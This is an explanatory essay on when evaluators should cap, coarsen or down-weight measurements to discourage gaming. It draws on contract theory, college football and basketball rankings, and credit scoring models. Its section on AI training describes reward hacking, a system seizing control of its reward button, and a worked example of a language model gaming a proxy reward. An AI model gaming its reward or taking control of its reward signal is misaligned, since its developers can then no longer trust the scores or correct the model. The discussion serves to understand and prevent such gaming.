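# When evaluators should discard information to avoid rewarding harmful optimization

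## Why an evaluator might score on less than it sees

Schools grade students, employers pay bonuses, sports leagues rank teams, and AI developers train systems by scoring their outputs. In each case, the evaluator (economists say "principal") is whoever or whatever assigns the score, reward or rank. The agent is the person, team or AI system that receives it and adapts to the scoring rule.

Evaluators usually try to measure more, and more precisely, but some discard part of what they have measured. A safety certifier runs detailed tests and then prints only "pass" on the box, and a football ranking can leave out the margin of victory. Coarsening means deliberately giving the same score to results that the evaluator could tell apart. Evaluators do this partly for cost and simplicity, and partly because of incentives. An agent can often raise a measurement without doing anything the evaluator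 values, and a score that ignores the measurement gives the agent less reason to try. Coarsening is still puzzling, because two well-established results, one from statistics and one from economics, suggest that evaluators should use the information they have.

### The case for using everything

Blackwell (1951), in *Comparison of Experiments*, called experiment A more informative than experiment B if a statistician who sees A can do at least as well in any decision as one who sees B. This holds whenever B is a garbled copy of A, meaning that someone who has A's result could produce B's by blurring it or adding noise. A rounded score is a garbled copy of the exact score, so a person deciding alone never gains by rounding, because they can always ignore the extra information (Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel, 2020, *Comparison of Information Structures for Zero-Sum Games and a Partial Converse*).

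More information can leave people worse off when more than one of them is deciding. Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel repeat an example in which two players guess aloud, one after the other, whether a card is red or black. If they name the same colour, each gets $2. If they differ, whoever is right gets $6 and the other gets nothing. When neither has seen the card, the second player contradicts the first and each expects $3. When both have seen it, both name the true colour and each gets $2. A player can't do better by ignoring the card, because guessing blindly against an opponent who names the true colour averages $1.

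In contract theory the counterpart of Blackwell's theorem is the informativeness principle. An employer sees output x, which depends on a worker's hidden effort a and on luck, and could let pay depend on a further signal y. Holmstrom (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, proved that adding y can make both sides better off if and only if y carries information about effort that x does not already carry. The signal is useless only when the joint probability of x and y splits into two factors,

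f(x, y; a) = g(x, y) · h(x, a),

so that effort enters through x alone. One of Holmstrom's examples is a repairman whose pay depends on how long a machine runs. If the employer can find out that the part that failed was outside the repairman's control, pay should be higher for the same running time. Noise is no excuse for leaving a signal out, either. A very noisy signal can enter the contract with a very small weight, and at small weights the extra risk for the worker is negligible beside the better incentive.

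The principle permits an evaluator to discard only data that carry no information about effort. Decades after stating it, Holmström gave the example of burglary insurance in his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2016). If a householder's precautions affect whether a break-in happens but not how much damage it does, a risk-neutral insurer should charge a fixed deductible and ignore the size of the loss. *The informativeness principle without the first-order approach* (2018) reports a common belief that the principle is the most robust result in the study of hidden effort.

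### What fails when the agent can change the signal

Neither result allows for gaming the measurement. In Blackwell's setting, the relation between the world and the measurement stays the same however the decision-maker uses the measurement. In Holmstrom's model, the agent does react, but it chooses only its effort, and the signals are noisy indicators of that effort or of luck. The agent has no way to raise the measurement through activity that produces nothing.

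Holmström describes how the American bank Wells Fargo rewarded branch managers for selling extra products to existing customers. As the sales goals tightened, some managers opened accounts without the customers' knowledge. These accounts brought in about $2.6 million, but the bank paid $185 million in penalties and lost much of a very good reputation. The number of extra accounts had presumably been a decent sign of real business when nobody was trying too hard to increase it.

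Holmström's lecture also gives a starker case that involves no fraud. A salesperson divides time between selling, which the firm can measure perfectly by counting sales, and looking after the firm's reputation, which it cannot measure at all. The firm needs both, and any commission on sales pulls time away from reputation. The best commission is therefore zero, assuming the salesperson will do some work on a fixed wage.

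The general name for this trouble is Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote in 1975 that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The popular version is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, a survey of open problems in the theory of AI agents, list four mechanisms:

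- Regressional: the measure is an imperfect guide, so the top scorers are partly lucky. A coach who picks basketball players by height alone will find them less good than their height suggested.
- Causal: the measure goes along with the goal without producing it. Carrying an umbrella does not bring rain.
- Extremal: the measure tracks the goal over the ordinary range and comes apart from it at extreme values.
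- Adversarial: somebody manipulates the measure.

Discarding data is the wrong response to the regressional form of Goodhart's law. Suppose the true value is nearly always within a few points of zero, and the instrument is off by exactly 10, up or down. A reading of 9 then almost certainly means a true value of −1, and an evaluator who knows how the instrument errs can recover the true value almost every time. Using all the data carefully is better in this case, as Blackwell's theorem implies. The argument for discarding data has to rest on the other Goodhart mechanisms, which Demski and Garrabrant expect to appear later, as optimization gets stronger.

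### How a reward trains an AI system

For AI systems, the pressure on the measure comes from training. In reinforcement learning, a system acts and receives a number, the reward, and an algorithm then adjusts the system to make actions with high rewards more likely. The policy is the rule the system uses to choose its actions, usually a large neural network. For a language model, the training algorithm repeatedly makes answers that scored above average slightly more likely and the rest slightly less likely. The algorithm has access only to the reward, not to what the developers intended.

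Sometimes a program can compute the reward, for instance by checking a sum or playing a game to its end. Nobody can write such a program for "a helpful answer", so developers train a reward model, a second network that learns from human or automatic judgements how to score outputs. Typically people compare pairs of answers and mark the better one, and the network learns to give the preferred answer a higher score. In the usual design, the gap between two scores determines the predicted chance that a person would prefer the higher-scoring answer. A gap of 0 means 50%, and a gap of 2 means about 88%.

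An evaluator's score is a proxy reward, a measurable stand-in for what the evaluator wants. Reward hacking means raising the proxy in ways that do not serve that aim, or that harm it. If the people comparing answers tend to prefer long, confident ones, padding and bluster will earn reward. Demski and Garrabrant describe the extreme case, in which a system is rewarded when its programmers press a button to show they are pleased. If the system is capable enough, it can get more reward by taking control of the button than by pleasing them.

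Developers commonly add a brake. They keep a copy of the model from before this training, the base policy, and charge the new policy for moving away from it. The charge is the KL penalty, after the mathematicians Kullback and Leibler, and training then maximizes

average reward − β × KL(policy, base policy).

The KL term takes each answer the new policy gives and averages the logarithm of the ratio of its new probability to its probability under the base policy; β sets the weight of this penalty. The policy that maximizes this expression multiplies the base policy's probability for each answer by exp(reward/β), then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one. The penalty discards no information and the reward still counts in full, so a large enough reward can outweigh the penalty for any amount of drift from the base policy.

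### A cap at ten

Suppose an agent can do honest work, which is worth 12 to the evaluator and scores 12, or gamed work, which is worth 2 and scores 30. The evaluator caps all scores at 10.

| Work | Worth to the evaluator | Raw score | Score with the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 12 | 12 | 10 |
| Honest, better | 15 | 15 | 10 |
| Gamed | 2 | 30 | 10 |

The cap removes gaming's 18-point advantage over honest work. Both now score the same, so the agent's choice depends on factors outside the score. For a person, the main factor is effort. If the effort is equivalent to losing 5 points for honest work and 3 for gaming, the agent still games. The agent works honestly when gaming would take more effort.

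For a language model trained with a KL penalty, the base policy breaks the tie. Suppose the base policy games one answer in a thousand, its other answers are honest and score 12, and β is 2. With raw scores, the formula above multiplies the odds of gaming by exp(18/2), about 8,100, so a fully optimized model would game 89% of the time. With the cap, the multiplier is 1 and gaming stays at one in a thousand.

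The middle row of the table shows the drawback of the cap. Work worth 15 and work worth 12 now look identical, and an agent who could deliver 15 has no reason to deliver more than 10. A gamer also needs to fake only a 10 instead of a 30, so the cap makes gaming easier as well as less rewarding.

### Other ways to discard

Rounding to pass or fail discards more than a cap does, because it also removes differences below the line. It also makes the reward jump at the line. Holmström describes salespeople with a monthly target who push sales into the next month once they have met the target or can no longer reach it. Paying in proportion to sales avoids this because each additional sale earns the same amount. This is an argument against caps and pass marks wherever agents can shift results across the line.

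Harbaugh and Rasmusen (2018), in *Coarse Grades*, defend pass-fail labels for a reason unrelated to gaming. Firms with middling products are more willing to apply for a certificate that hides their exact quality. Suppose quality is uniformly distributed from 0 to 1 and applying costs 0.4. In their model, exact grades then attract only products above 0.8, while a pass mark at 0.5 attracts the whole upper half and lowers the public's mean squared error about quality from 0.043 to 0.021. The argument applies only when firms can choose not to apply. Of the 174 voluntary eco-labels that Harbaugh and Rasmusen checked, 5 gave fine or exact grades, while all 5 mandatory labels did.

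An evaluator can also ignore a whole channel and keep the others at full precision. If the gamed work in the table got 28 of its 30 points from slick presentation, and the honest work got none that way, a score that left out presentation would put the honest work ahead, which the cap could not do. Prat (2005), in *The Wrong Kind of Transparency*, models an adviser who wants to look able. In this model, information about consequences helps the principal, but observing the adviser's action does harm. One of two actions, 0 or 1, is right, with equal chances. Half of all advisers are able, and they always recognize when action 1 is right but can only guess when action 0 is right. The others guess every time. A hunch in favour of action 1 is therefore a sign of ability, so an adviser whose action is observed recommends 1 whatever the hunch, and is right half the time. If the principal commits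 to looking only at whether the advice turned out right, the adviser's best choice is to follow the hunch, and the success rate rises to 5/8. The principal also learns something about who is able.

Down-weighting keeps a measurement but gives it less influence on the decision than its predictive value warrants. Holmström uses a simple model to show why this can help. The score is the sum of real work and manipulation, but the employer values only the real work. Suppose, for example, that each activity costs the agent half the square of its amount and the employer pays α per point. The agent then does α of each. The value of the real work minus the cost of both activities is α − α², which peaks at α = 1/2. At α = 1 it is zero, because the cost of manipulation equals the net value of the real work.

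Finally, an evaluator can pick at random among high-scoring options instead of taking the top scorer, which guards against a score that is least trustworthy at the very top. If one option in a hundred is gamed and scores 30 while no other scores above 15, taking the top scorer always selects the gamed one, while a random draw from the best ten selects it one time in ten. Holmström says the informativeness principle rules out randomization, but he is referring to random pay, which adds risk without providing information.

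### Commitment, and what to compare

These schemes can unravel if the evaluator cannot commit to them, which means keeping to the announced rule even when using more data would look better afterwards. Suppose the cap has worked and everyone has done honest work. The raw scores are now trustworthy, so the evaluator has good reason to prefer a 15 to a 12. Agents who expect this will not believe that the evaluator will apply the cap. *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) shows formally why an evaluator who cares only about accuracy would want the ability to commit.

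Knowing less can help an evaluator that cannot commit in advance to how it will respond to results. Crémer (1995), in *Arm's Length Relationships*, showed that making information about an agent easier to get can weaken the agent's incentives, because the principal finds it harder to commit to threats. An employer who can easily learn why a result was bad will be tempted to excuse it. *Learning from Manipulable Signals* (2020) models a principal who must decide when to give up on a project whose results the agent can inflate with effort. Too much transparency encourages so much inflation that the principal may learn less, and some noise in the monitoring may help. AI developers can commit more easily in one respect, since they fix the reward in code before a training run, though they can rewrite it before the next one.

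Discarding information is worthwhile if the gaming it prevents would do more harm than the evaluator's reduced ability to tell results apart. In the cap example, suppose the evaluator chooses between two pieces of honest work, worth 12 and 15. With the cap, it has to pick at random and gets 13.5 on average, a loss of 1.5. Without the cap, one of the agents games in some share p of decisions, and the evaluator then picks work worth 2 instead of 15, a loss of 13. If the cap stops all gaming, it improves the average result when 13p exceeds 1.5, which means gaming would spoil more than about 12% of decisions. If the cap stops only some gaming, the evaluator will sometimes pick gamed work at random, so the threshold is higher. An evaluator can often estimate the 1.5 from old scores, but p is much harder to estimate because it depends on how agents would behave under a rule that may never have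 been in force.

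## College football rankings that ignored the margin of victory

From 1998, the top division of American college football used a formula to rank its teams and matched the top two in a national title game. The division had more than a hundred teams and no playoff, and each team played only about a dozen games, so most pairs of teams never met. The Bowl Championship Series (BCS), an agreement among six major conferences (leagues of universities) and Notre Dame, produced the rankings, which also affected who played in the other major end-of-season games, known as bowls. *Random Walker Ranking for NCAA Division I-A Football*, by Callaghan, Mucha and Porter, gives projected payouts of $14 million to $17 million per team for these games in 2007.

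The BCS was the evaluator, and the coaches were the agents. A coach whose team is almost certain to win can leave the best players on the field and keep scoring, which Americans call running up the score. This embarrasses the opponent and risks injuries without changing who wins.

The formula combined a poll of sportswriters, a poll of coaches, each team's record, the strength of its schedule and computer ratings. Each computer rating came from an outside analyst's algorithm, which turned the season's results into a number for every team. In 2001, four of the eight algorithms used the margin of victory. *If You're Keeping Score at Home, You Must Be Tired*, a Los Angeles Times article from that November, lists some of one Saturday's results: Florida 71, Vanderbilt 13; Oklahoma 58, Tulsa 0; Nebraska 51, Kansas 7.

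On June 25, 2002, the BCS announced that its computer ratings would no longer use margin of victory. Rosenblatt (2002) reports in *BCS Makes a Few Tweaks to Its Formula* that the aim was to stop teams from running up the score to improve their standing. "The coaches didn't want it and the athletic directors didn't want it," said Mike Tranghese, the conference commissioner who coordinated the BCS that year. Two rankers, Herman Matthews and David Rothman, left rather than change their methods, but others complied. Palm recalls in *The BCS Era* that Peter Wolfe removed margins from his ratings, the New York Times brought in a consultant to do the same, and Jeff Sagarin built a separate rating for the BCS.

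The BCS had a second reason for the change. In the 2001 season, Oregon was second in both polls but fourth in the BCS standings. Nebraska went to the title game instead, although it had lost 62–30 to Colorado at the end of the regular season. Tranghese recalled that Oregon had won about half a dozen games by less than a touchdown. The four algorithms that ignored margins ranked Oregon second or third, and the four that counted them ranked it between sixth and eighth. Palm says the 2002 change was an attempt to prevent a repeat, and reckons the new formula would have put Oregon second. UPI reported at the time that the BCS was responding to mounting criticism. Critics of the 2001 standings thought the margins had produced the wrong answer, so the BCS wasn't simply giving up accuracy to improve incentives. The BCS had also revised its formula after a dispute over the 2000 season, so coaches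 had little reason to trust that it would keep any version.

### What the rankings lost

In 2010, Sagarin and another BCS ranker, Kenneth Massey, each produced two sets of ratings, one for the BCS and one that used scores. CBS News' *Throw Out The Scores?* compared the ratings for one week of that season.

| Rating | Auburn | Boise State |
|---|---|---|
| Sagarin, scores ignored | 1st | 13th |
| Sagarin, scores counted | 15th | 5th |
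| Massey, scores ignored | 1st | 7th |
| Massey, scores counted | 5th | 3rd |

Auburn played in a strong conference and had won several games narrowly, while Boise State played in a weaker one and usually won by a lot. Sagarin's preferred rating, which combines his other two, had Auburn sixth and Boise State seventh. The twelve places between them in the BCS version therefore came almost entirely from leaving out the scores. Massey's ratings moved in the same direction, but by less.

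A team with a weak schedule can't prove it is great just by winning, because good teams and great teams both beat weak opponents nearly every time. Suppose luck shifts the margin of each game by a normally distributed amount with a standard deviation of about 15 points. A great team, 36 points better than its opponents, then wins 99% of its games and has a 91% chance of winning twelve in a row. A good team, 24 points better, wins about 95% of its games and has a 51% chance of winning all twelve. Twelve straight wins are therefore less than twice as likely for a great team as for a good one, whereas an average margin of 36 points over those games is about 46 times as likely.

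If the opponents were 24 points stronger, wins and losses would distinguish the two teams much better. The great team would expect to win nine or ten of the twelve games, and the good team six. Boise State didn't have such a schedule, and Sagarin said that in a system without scores, a team in its position "can't escape past a certain point, even if you're undefeated".

Barrow, Drayer and colleagues (2013), in *Ranking rankings*, tested whether using scores makes rankings better at predicting games. They compared two versions of eight ranking methods, one using only wins and losses and the other using score differences. Their data covered 56 seasons of college football, 22 of college basketball, 32 of professional basketball and 112 of professional baseball. They split each season's games into twenty parts, hid one part at a time, ranked the teams on the remaining games and checked how well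 the ranking predicted the hidden ones. In the two college sports, the versions with score differences usually predicted better, and the difference was statistically significant. The tests compare the order in which the methods finish each season, so they can show that scores help but not how many more games a ranker would call correctly.

In a note quoted by the sports site Bleacher Report, Sagarin had similarly called the BCS version of his own ratings less accurate at predicting upcoming games than a rating based on score margins alone.

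Losing this information matters more because the season is short. Feldman (2026), in *The Science and Mythology of Sports Rankings*, lists 12 or 13 games per team in top-division college football, compared with 55 to 60 in college baseball. Wins and losses alone may carry enough information over a long season, but over twelve games one lucky bounce can move a team several places.

### The best team or the most deserving one

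How much the loss of predictive accuracy matters depends on what the ranking is for. Massey agreed that a more comprehensive rating would include scores, but he didn't think leaving them out disadvantaged Boise State. He thought the BCS existed to match the two teams that most deserved to play for the title, and that ignoring margins was a little truer to the real goal of sport, which is to win.

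Feldman distinguishes the best team, which is the one most likely to do well in future games, from the most deserving team, which has the strongest record in games already played. Future results can test a predictive ranking, but they can't settle which team is most deserving, because that depends on how much one thinks a win, a hard schedule or a head-to-head result should count. The National Collegiate Athletic Association (NCAA), which governs most American college sport, uses both ideas. Its basketball committee leans towards results when choosing teams for the championship tournament, and towards predictive ratings when placing them in the draw.

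The BCS never told its rankers whether to reward past performance or predict future games. Stern (2006), in *In Favor of A Quantitative Boycott of the Bowl Championship Series*, gave this as one reason for all quantitative analysts to withdraw. Stern argued that a ranking meant to reward performance should value wins more than scores, while scores are useful for predicting future games. Callaghan and colleagues similarly asked whether the "top two" teams were those with the best seasons overall or those playing best at the end.

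The result from Barrow and colleagues doesn't show that the BCS threw away anything it needed if it wanted to pick the most deserving teams. But judging which teams are deserving still requires knowing how good their opponents were, and margins help with that. The BCS could have used scores to rate the opponents and then credited each team only for winning. Coaches would then have had little to gain from running up the score, since a heavier defeat makes the beaten opponent look weaker.

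College lacrosse now has a version of the same dispute. The NCAA Power Index, a rating that several NCAA sports use, ignores goal margins. *Comparing Powerwise (PWR) and the NCAA Power Index (NPI)* (2026), a paper advising the men's lacrosse committee, argues that goal differences are better evidence than win-loss records for judging both how strong a team is and how much it deserves a tournament place. It says the Power Index and a rival rating disagree mostly because only the rival includes goal margins.

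Bill Hancock, the BCS's executive director, defended the rule on more practical grounds. BCS officials didn't dispute that it discarded information, but the commissioners had decided that "the price was too high in terms of sportsmanship". Hancock added in 2010 that he had never seen the omission affect the final standings.

This is less reassuring than it sounds, because the computer ratings made up only a third of the formula by then, so a large error in them could disappear in the total. If Palm is right about Oregon, the treatment of margins probably did decide who played for the title in 2001. CBS News also pointed out that the rule could hurt an unusually large number of contenders in 2010, so the earlier seasons were a weak test.

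### Whether coaches stopped running up the score

The rule's benefit is harder to establish than its drawback. No known study compares blowouts before and after 2002, although the scores are public. A simple count wouldn't show whether the rule reduced blowouts, because they might have become rarer without it. Salaga, who studied competitive balance in college football, found that games within individual conferences had grown closer over time. A better test would compare title contenders with teams that had no chance of a major bowl, because only the contenders had much reason to care about the BCS formula.

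The rule may have had only a small effect, because it applied only to the computer ratings, which counted for 25% of the formula in 2002, and only half of the previous year's algorithms had used margins. Poll voters could still see every score, and by 2010 the polls made up two thirds of the formula. Defenders of this arrangement argued that a person who has watched a game can discount a lopsided score that came from a couple of fluke plays. Sagarin replied that there was no point in having a computer if human judgement would decide what the real score had been.

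Coaches believed that voters noticed the margin of victory. Logan (2007), in *Whoa, Nellie! Empirical Tests of College Football's Conventional Wisdom*, quotes several of them from October 2002, early in the first season under the new rule. Texas had just beaten Tulane 49–0 and moved up to second in the writers' poll. Its coach, Mack Brown, said the team would have dropped after a 7–6 win. Phillip Fulmer of Tennessee approved of the rule and admitted that he had thought about margins late in games his team was winning comfortably. Five years later he said that the rankings still pushed coaches to make their teams look as dominant as they could. Oklahoma's coach, Bob Stoops, admitted trying to hold down the score at the end of a loss so that voters wouldn't see a more lopsided result.

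The coaches may have been wrong about the voters. In the published version of the study, *Econometric tests of American college football's conventional wisdom*, Logan (2010) followed 25 prominent teams through the Associated Press writers' poll from 1980 to 2004. Each voter ranks 25 teams, giving 25 points to the first, 24 to the second and so on. Logan estimated how the result of each game changed a team's total from one week to the next. A win by more than 17 points (14, according to a note to the main results) added about 8 more points than an ordinary win, equivalent to one voter in eight moving the team up a place. This difference could easily be due to chance. A heavy defeat lowered a team's total by nearly 50 points more than an ordinary defeat.

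Logan concluded that the benefit of winning big was negligible. If that is right, the old computer ratings were the only part of the formula that rewarded running up the score, and the BCS removed the whole incentive. But some of the study's other estimates are less favourable to this view. When Logan allowed for differences between teams and between seasons, a blowout win was worth a statistically significant 16 to 27 poll points. In the last regular-season poll of 2006, 32 points separated the fourth and fifth teams. In the working paper, Logan also used the exact margin instead of a yes-or-no measure of blowouts, and found no significant effect of the margin by itself.

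In *Expectations and Voting in the NCAA Football Polls*, Paul, Weinbach and Coate (2007) compared each result with the point spread, the margin by which the betting market expects the favourite to win. Teams that beat the spread gained votes in both the writers' and the coaches' polls, while those that won by less than the spread lost votes.

The two findings can both be true. Logan would count a 20-point win as a blowout even if the market had expected a 30-point win, while voters would mark the team down for falling short. Averaged over many games, blowouts might then appear to earn very little even though voters were watching the margin closely. If Paul and colleagues are right, a heavy favourite still had a reason to keep scoring after 2002. Coaches also act on what they think voters want, so the incentive could survive even if Logan is right about the voters.

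Ignoring margins can invite a different kind of gaming. Feldman warns that when a formula counts only wins and losses, teams may avoid risky opponents and choose schedules to suit the formula. This is hard to do well in football because, as Logan notes, teams set their schedules years ahead, before anyone knows how good the opponents will be.

On this evidence, the BCS probably made a poor trade if its purpose was to improve incentives. It gave up information that improves prediction, while the voters, whose influence was growing, could still see the margins. Massey's argument is a better defence of the rule, but it isn't about incentives. If a title should reward only winning, margins don't belong in the formula even if no coach ever runs up a score.

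### Capping the margin in one place only

College basketball had a similar problem within a single formula. By January 2019, the NCAA had replaced its old basketball rating with the NCAA Evaluation Tool (NET), which ranked all 353 men's teams in the top division. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Meet the NET* lists scoring margin, capped at 10 points a game, as one factor. Another factor, net efficiency, was the difference between a team's offensive and defensive efficiency, and it had no cap.

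Net efficiency is the margin of victory per possession. Suppose each side has the ball 70 times. A team that wins 80–70 has a net efficiency of 0.14, and a team that wins 100–70 has 0.43. The capped margin is 10 in both games, but the second team still gets credit for its extra 20 points through net efficiency, which has no cap. CBS Sports' *The NCAA overhauls the NET ratings* pointed out that net efficiency had the second-largest weight in the original formula, so the NCAA had never really capped the margin.

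In 2020 the NCAA dropped the capped margin and two measures of winning percentage. It adjusted net efficiency for the opponent and the location of the game, and gave it the largest weight in the formula. CBS Sports expected this to favour the big schools, which could make up for playing some weak opponents by running up the score. Villanova's coach, Jay Wright, had said in 2019 that his team would do nothing differently about efficiency, because teams already try to be efficient in order to win. That is true for most of a game, but not for the last few minutes of a game already won. The NCAA keeps most of the formula secret, so a coach can't calculate how much another basket would help, but can be fairly sure that it would.

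A cap is more likely to work when the margin can't affect the rating in any other way. *Introducing Powerwise (PWR)* (2025) proposes a rating for men's lacrosse that counts margins only up to 7 goals. A coach whose team leads by seven gains nothing in the rating from another goal, but a six-goal win still counts for more than a one-goal win. The designers picked 7 by intuition. Wesley Colley, whose football ratings the BCS used, had left scores out to avoid ad hoc adjustments like this.

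Feldman notes that a very low cap makes the rating close to a win-loss record, while a very high one leaves the temptation to run up the score. The average margin is about 6 goals in men's lacrosse and 19 points in top-division football, so a football cap proportional to the lacrosse one would be about 22 points. In the earlier example, the great team would reach that cap in about 82% of its games against weak opponents and the good team in about 55%. Over twelve games, the capped margins would separate the two teams considerably better than wins alone, and neither coach would have any reason to keep scoring once ahead by 22 points.

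## An economic model of giving manipulable data less weight

The BCS could have given margin of victory less weight in its computer ratings instead of dropping it. Frankel and Kartik built a model that can be used to work out how much less weight a manipulable measurement should get. One of their examples is a lender that uses credit scores.

People can raise their credit scores without becoming safer borrowers. In *Scoring Strategic Agents*, Ball (2019) gives the example of someone who spreads spending across several credit cards, which lowers their credit utilization rate and helps their score but doesn't change their risk of default. Ball's model depends on borrowers differing in how well they can do this or how much they care about it.

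### The lender's problem

Each borrower has a true quality η, which is the score they would have if they did no gaming, and a gaming ability γ. The lender sees only the actual score x and sets the loan terms y by a linear rule:

y = βx + a constant.

A higher y means better terms, and the weight β is how much the terms improve for each extra point of score. The lender wants y to match η, so its loss is the average of (y − η)².

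Borrowers know the rule. Adding d points by gaming costs a borrower d²/(2mγ), where m measures how easy the score is to manipulate, so each further point costs more than the last. The borrower stops when the next point costs as much as it brings in, which happens at d = mβγ. The lender therefore sees

x = η + mβγ.

If every borrower had the same γ, gaming would not harm the lender, because everyone would add the same number of points and the lender could subtract them by adjusting the constant. When γ varies, a borrower can score high by being creditworthy or by being good at gaming, and a larger β increases the share of the score that comes from gaming.

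Suppose the lender collects data while its rule is in force and calculates the best linear estimate of η from x. Its loss then splits into two parts:

loss = average of (estimate − η)² + average of (y − estimate)².

The first part is the information loss, the error that would remain even if the lender made the best linear use of the scores. The second is the misallocation loss, the extra error from setting terms that differ from the best estimate. The two losses add up because the errors of a best linear estimate are uncorrelated with the score, and y and the estimate both depend only on the score.

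The arithmetic is easiest when η and γ are independent, both have variance 1, and m = 1. Substituting x into the lender's rule gives

y − η = β²γ − (1 − β)η + a constant.

The lender picks the constant that makes the average error zero, which leaves

loss = (1 − β)² + β⁴.

The first term is the loss from responding too little to real differences between borrowers. The second is the loss from letting gaming affect the loan terms. It grows with the fourth power of β because the weight both encourages borrowers to game and multiplies the points they gain.

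The best linear estimate of η weights the score by 1/(1 + β²). The information loss is then β²/(1 + β²), and the rest of the loss is misallocation.

| Weight the lender uses | Weight the resulting data justify | Information loss | Misallocation loss | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.59 | 0.74 | 0.258 | 0.031 | 0.289 |
| 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.318 | 0 | 0.318 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 1 |

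A naive lender would choose a weight of 1 based on scores from before anyone had a reason to game them. Borrowers would then game the scores so much that the lender would do no better than if it ignored them. Using the new data, the lender would lower the weight to 0.5. Borrowers would respond by gaming less, so the next estimate would be 0.8, then 0.61, then 0.73. The weight eventually settles at about 0.68, which Frankel and Kartik call a fixed point. At that weight, the lender is responding optimally to data from borrowers who are responding optimally to the lender.

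The lender can still do better by using a lower weight. Moving from 0.68 to 0.67 reduces its information loss by about 0.006 and raises its misallocation loss by only about 0.0004. Misallocation loss is zero at the fixed point, so a small step away barely raises it, while the drop in gaming reduces information loss by much more. Total loss is lowest at a weight of about 0.59. Frankel and Kartik prove that the best weight is always above zero and below any positive fixed point. When η and γ are independent, it lies between 79% and 100% of the fixed-point weight, and it is closest to 79% when the score is very easy to manipulate.

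### Why the lender has to commit

At a weight of 0.59, borrowers game less and their scores become more reliable, which justifies a weight of 0.74. A lender that switched to 0.74 before borrowers changed their behavior would cut its loss from 0.289 to 0.258. Once borrowers adjusted, they would game more and the loss would rise to 0.370. A lender that keeps refitting the weight to borrowers' current behavior ends up back at 0.68, with a loss of 0.318. To keep its loss at 0.289, it has to stay at 0.59 even though its own analysts can show that the current scores justify a higher weight.

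Frankel and Kartik think a dominant firm such as Google could do this with its search rankings, because website owners adapt to Google's rule. But if one bank among many competitors gave credit scores less weight on its own, borrowers would game the scores as much as before, and the bank would just make worse decisions than its rivals. A competitive market should therefore settle at the fixed point, and moving below it would take regulation or collusion. Frankel and Kartik suggest that college admissions work the same way, so that more competition between colleges makes admissions less accurate.

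In the worked case, commitment reduces the loss by about 9%, which is close to the largest reduction possible when quality and gaming ability are independent. The reduction can be far larger when the worst agents are also the most inclined to game. This is plausible for online sellers, since those who buy fake reviews may also cut corners on the product. Gaming then narrows the differences between ratings, because bad sellers inflate theirs the most. If it halves those differences, the platform can restore them with a weight of 2. But a platform that keeps re-estimating may find that a weight slightly above 2 fits the data better. Raising the weight narrows the differences further, which seems to justify another increase. In an extreme case that Frankel and Kartik identify, this continues until the ratings carry almost no information about quality, although a platform that had committed to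 a weight of about 2 would have judged sellers almost perfectly.

There is some field evidence that accounting for manipulation helps. Ball describes an experiment by Björkegren and colleagues, who estimated a similar model and found that its rule outperformed one trained without regard to manipulation. Because the comparison was with a rule that ignored manipulation, it doesn't isolate what commitment adds over repeated re-estimation.

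### A score that hides its ingredients

A bank that can't commit may still get part of the benefit if an intermediary reads the data for it. In Ball's model, the intermediary sees several features of a borrower, such as the length of their credit history and how much of their credit they use. It combines them into one score and shows the bank only that score. The intermediary wants the bank's decisions to be accurate and fixes its formula in advance, but the bank can use the score however it likes. Ball has in mind FICO, whose credit score has about 90% of the American market.

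A linear score of this kind achieves nothing when there is only one feature. If the intermediary reported 0.59 times the raw figure, the lender could scale the report back up and return to 0.68. With two features, the lender sees only their weighted sum and can't separate them. The intermediary can then give too little weight to the feature where borrowers' ability to game varies most, and too much to the other, while keeping the score right on average. Even if the lender knows the formula exactly, its best response is to take the score at face value.

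In one of Ball's examples, two features are equally informative about quality, but gaming ability varies twice as widely on the second. If quality has a variance of 1, Ball's equations give these weights and errors:

| Arrangement | Weight on first feature | Weight on second feature | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lender sees both features | 0.338 | 0.285 | 0.3770 |
| Lender sees only the score | 0.350 | 0.273 | 0.3764 |
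| Lender sees both and can commit | 0.332 | 0.262 | 0.3747 |

A lender who could see the features behind the score would want to change the weights to 0.335 and 0.289, and hiding the features prevents this. The score reduces the error by only about 0.15%, roughly a quarter of what full commitment would achieve. Ball proves that some improvement is nearly always possible with more than one feature, but its size varies by case, and there is none if the two features are equally informative and equally easy to game.

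Ball also finds that the score should underweight more informative features by more, relative to what the data would justify. A lender relies heavily on such features, so borrowers have more reason to manipulate them. The arrangement also requires the intermediary to withhold the individual features from the lender. Ball models only one intermediary and leaves open whether competing intermediaries could preserve any of the gain.

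### When only part of the work can be measured

Gaming does harm in these models by making the evaluator's estimates worse. Rewarding a measurement can also take time away from other work that the evaluator wants, which is why the best commission for Holmström's salesperson was zero. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) discusses a proposal to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking, writing and speaking in order to teach the basic skills that the tests covered.

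In the main version of the model, the agent's effort cost depends only on total attention across all tasks. A teacher on a fixed salary, for example, might willingly work 40 hours a week and divide the time as the school would like. If the school adds a bonus of even $1 for each hour's worth of progress in tested skills, moving an hour to those skills earns the teacher $1 and takes no extra effort. A teacher who cares only about pay and effort will move all 40 hours. If the school can't do without the untested skills, its best bonus is also zero, even though the informativeness principle would include accurate tests in the contract if the tested skills were the whole job.

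The result is harsher than Frankel and Kartik's, in which the best weight is never zero. In their model a small weight causes only a little gaming, but here a small bonus can redirect all of the teacher's attention. Holmstrom and Milgrom conclude more generally that incentives for one task should be weaker when the tasks competing with it for attention are harder to measure.

They also suggest dividing the work differently, so that the measurement can be used without this side effect. If one teacher teaches basic skills and another teaches writing and discussion, the school can pay the first by results and the second a fixed salary. In their model, an employer should make jobs differ as widely as possible in how easy they are to measure, even when the workers are identical. They point out that a freelance writer may be paid by the word while a staff reporter on the same publication gets a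 salary. This fits the theory, although freelancers and staff differ in many other ways.

### Hiding the weights

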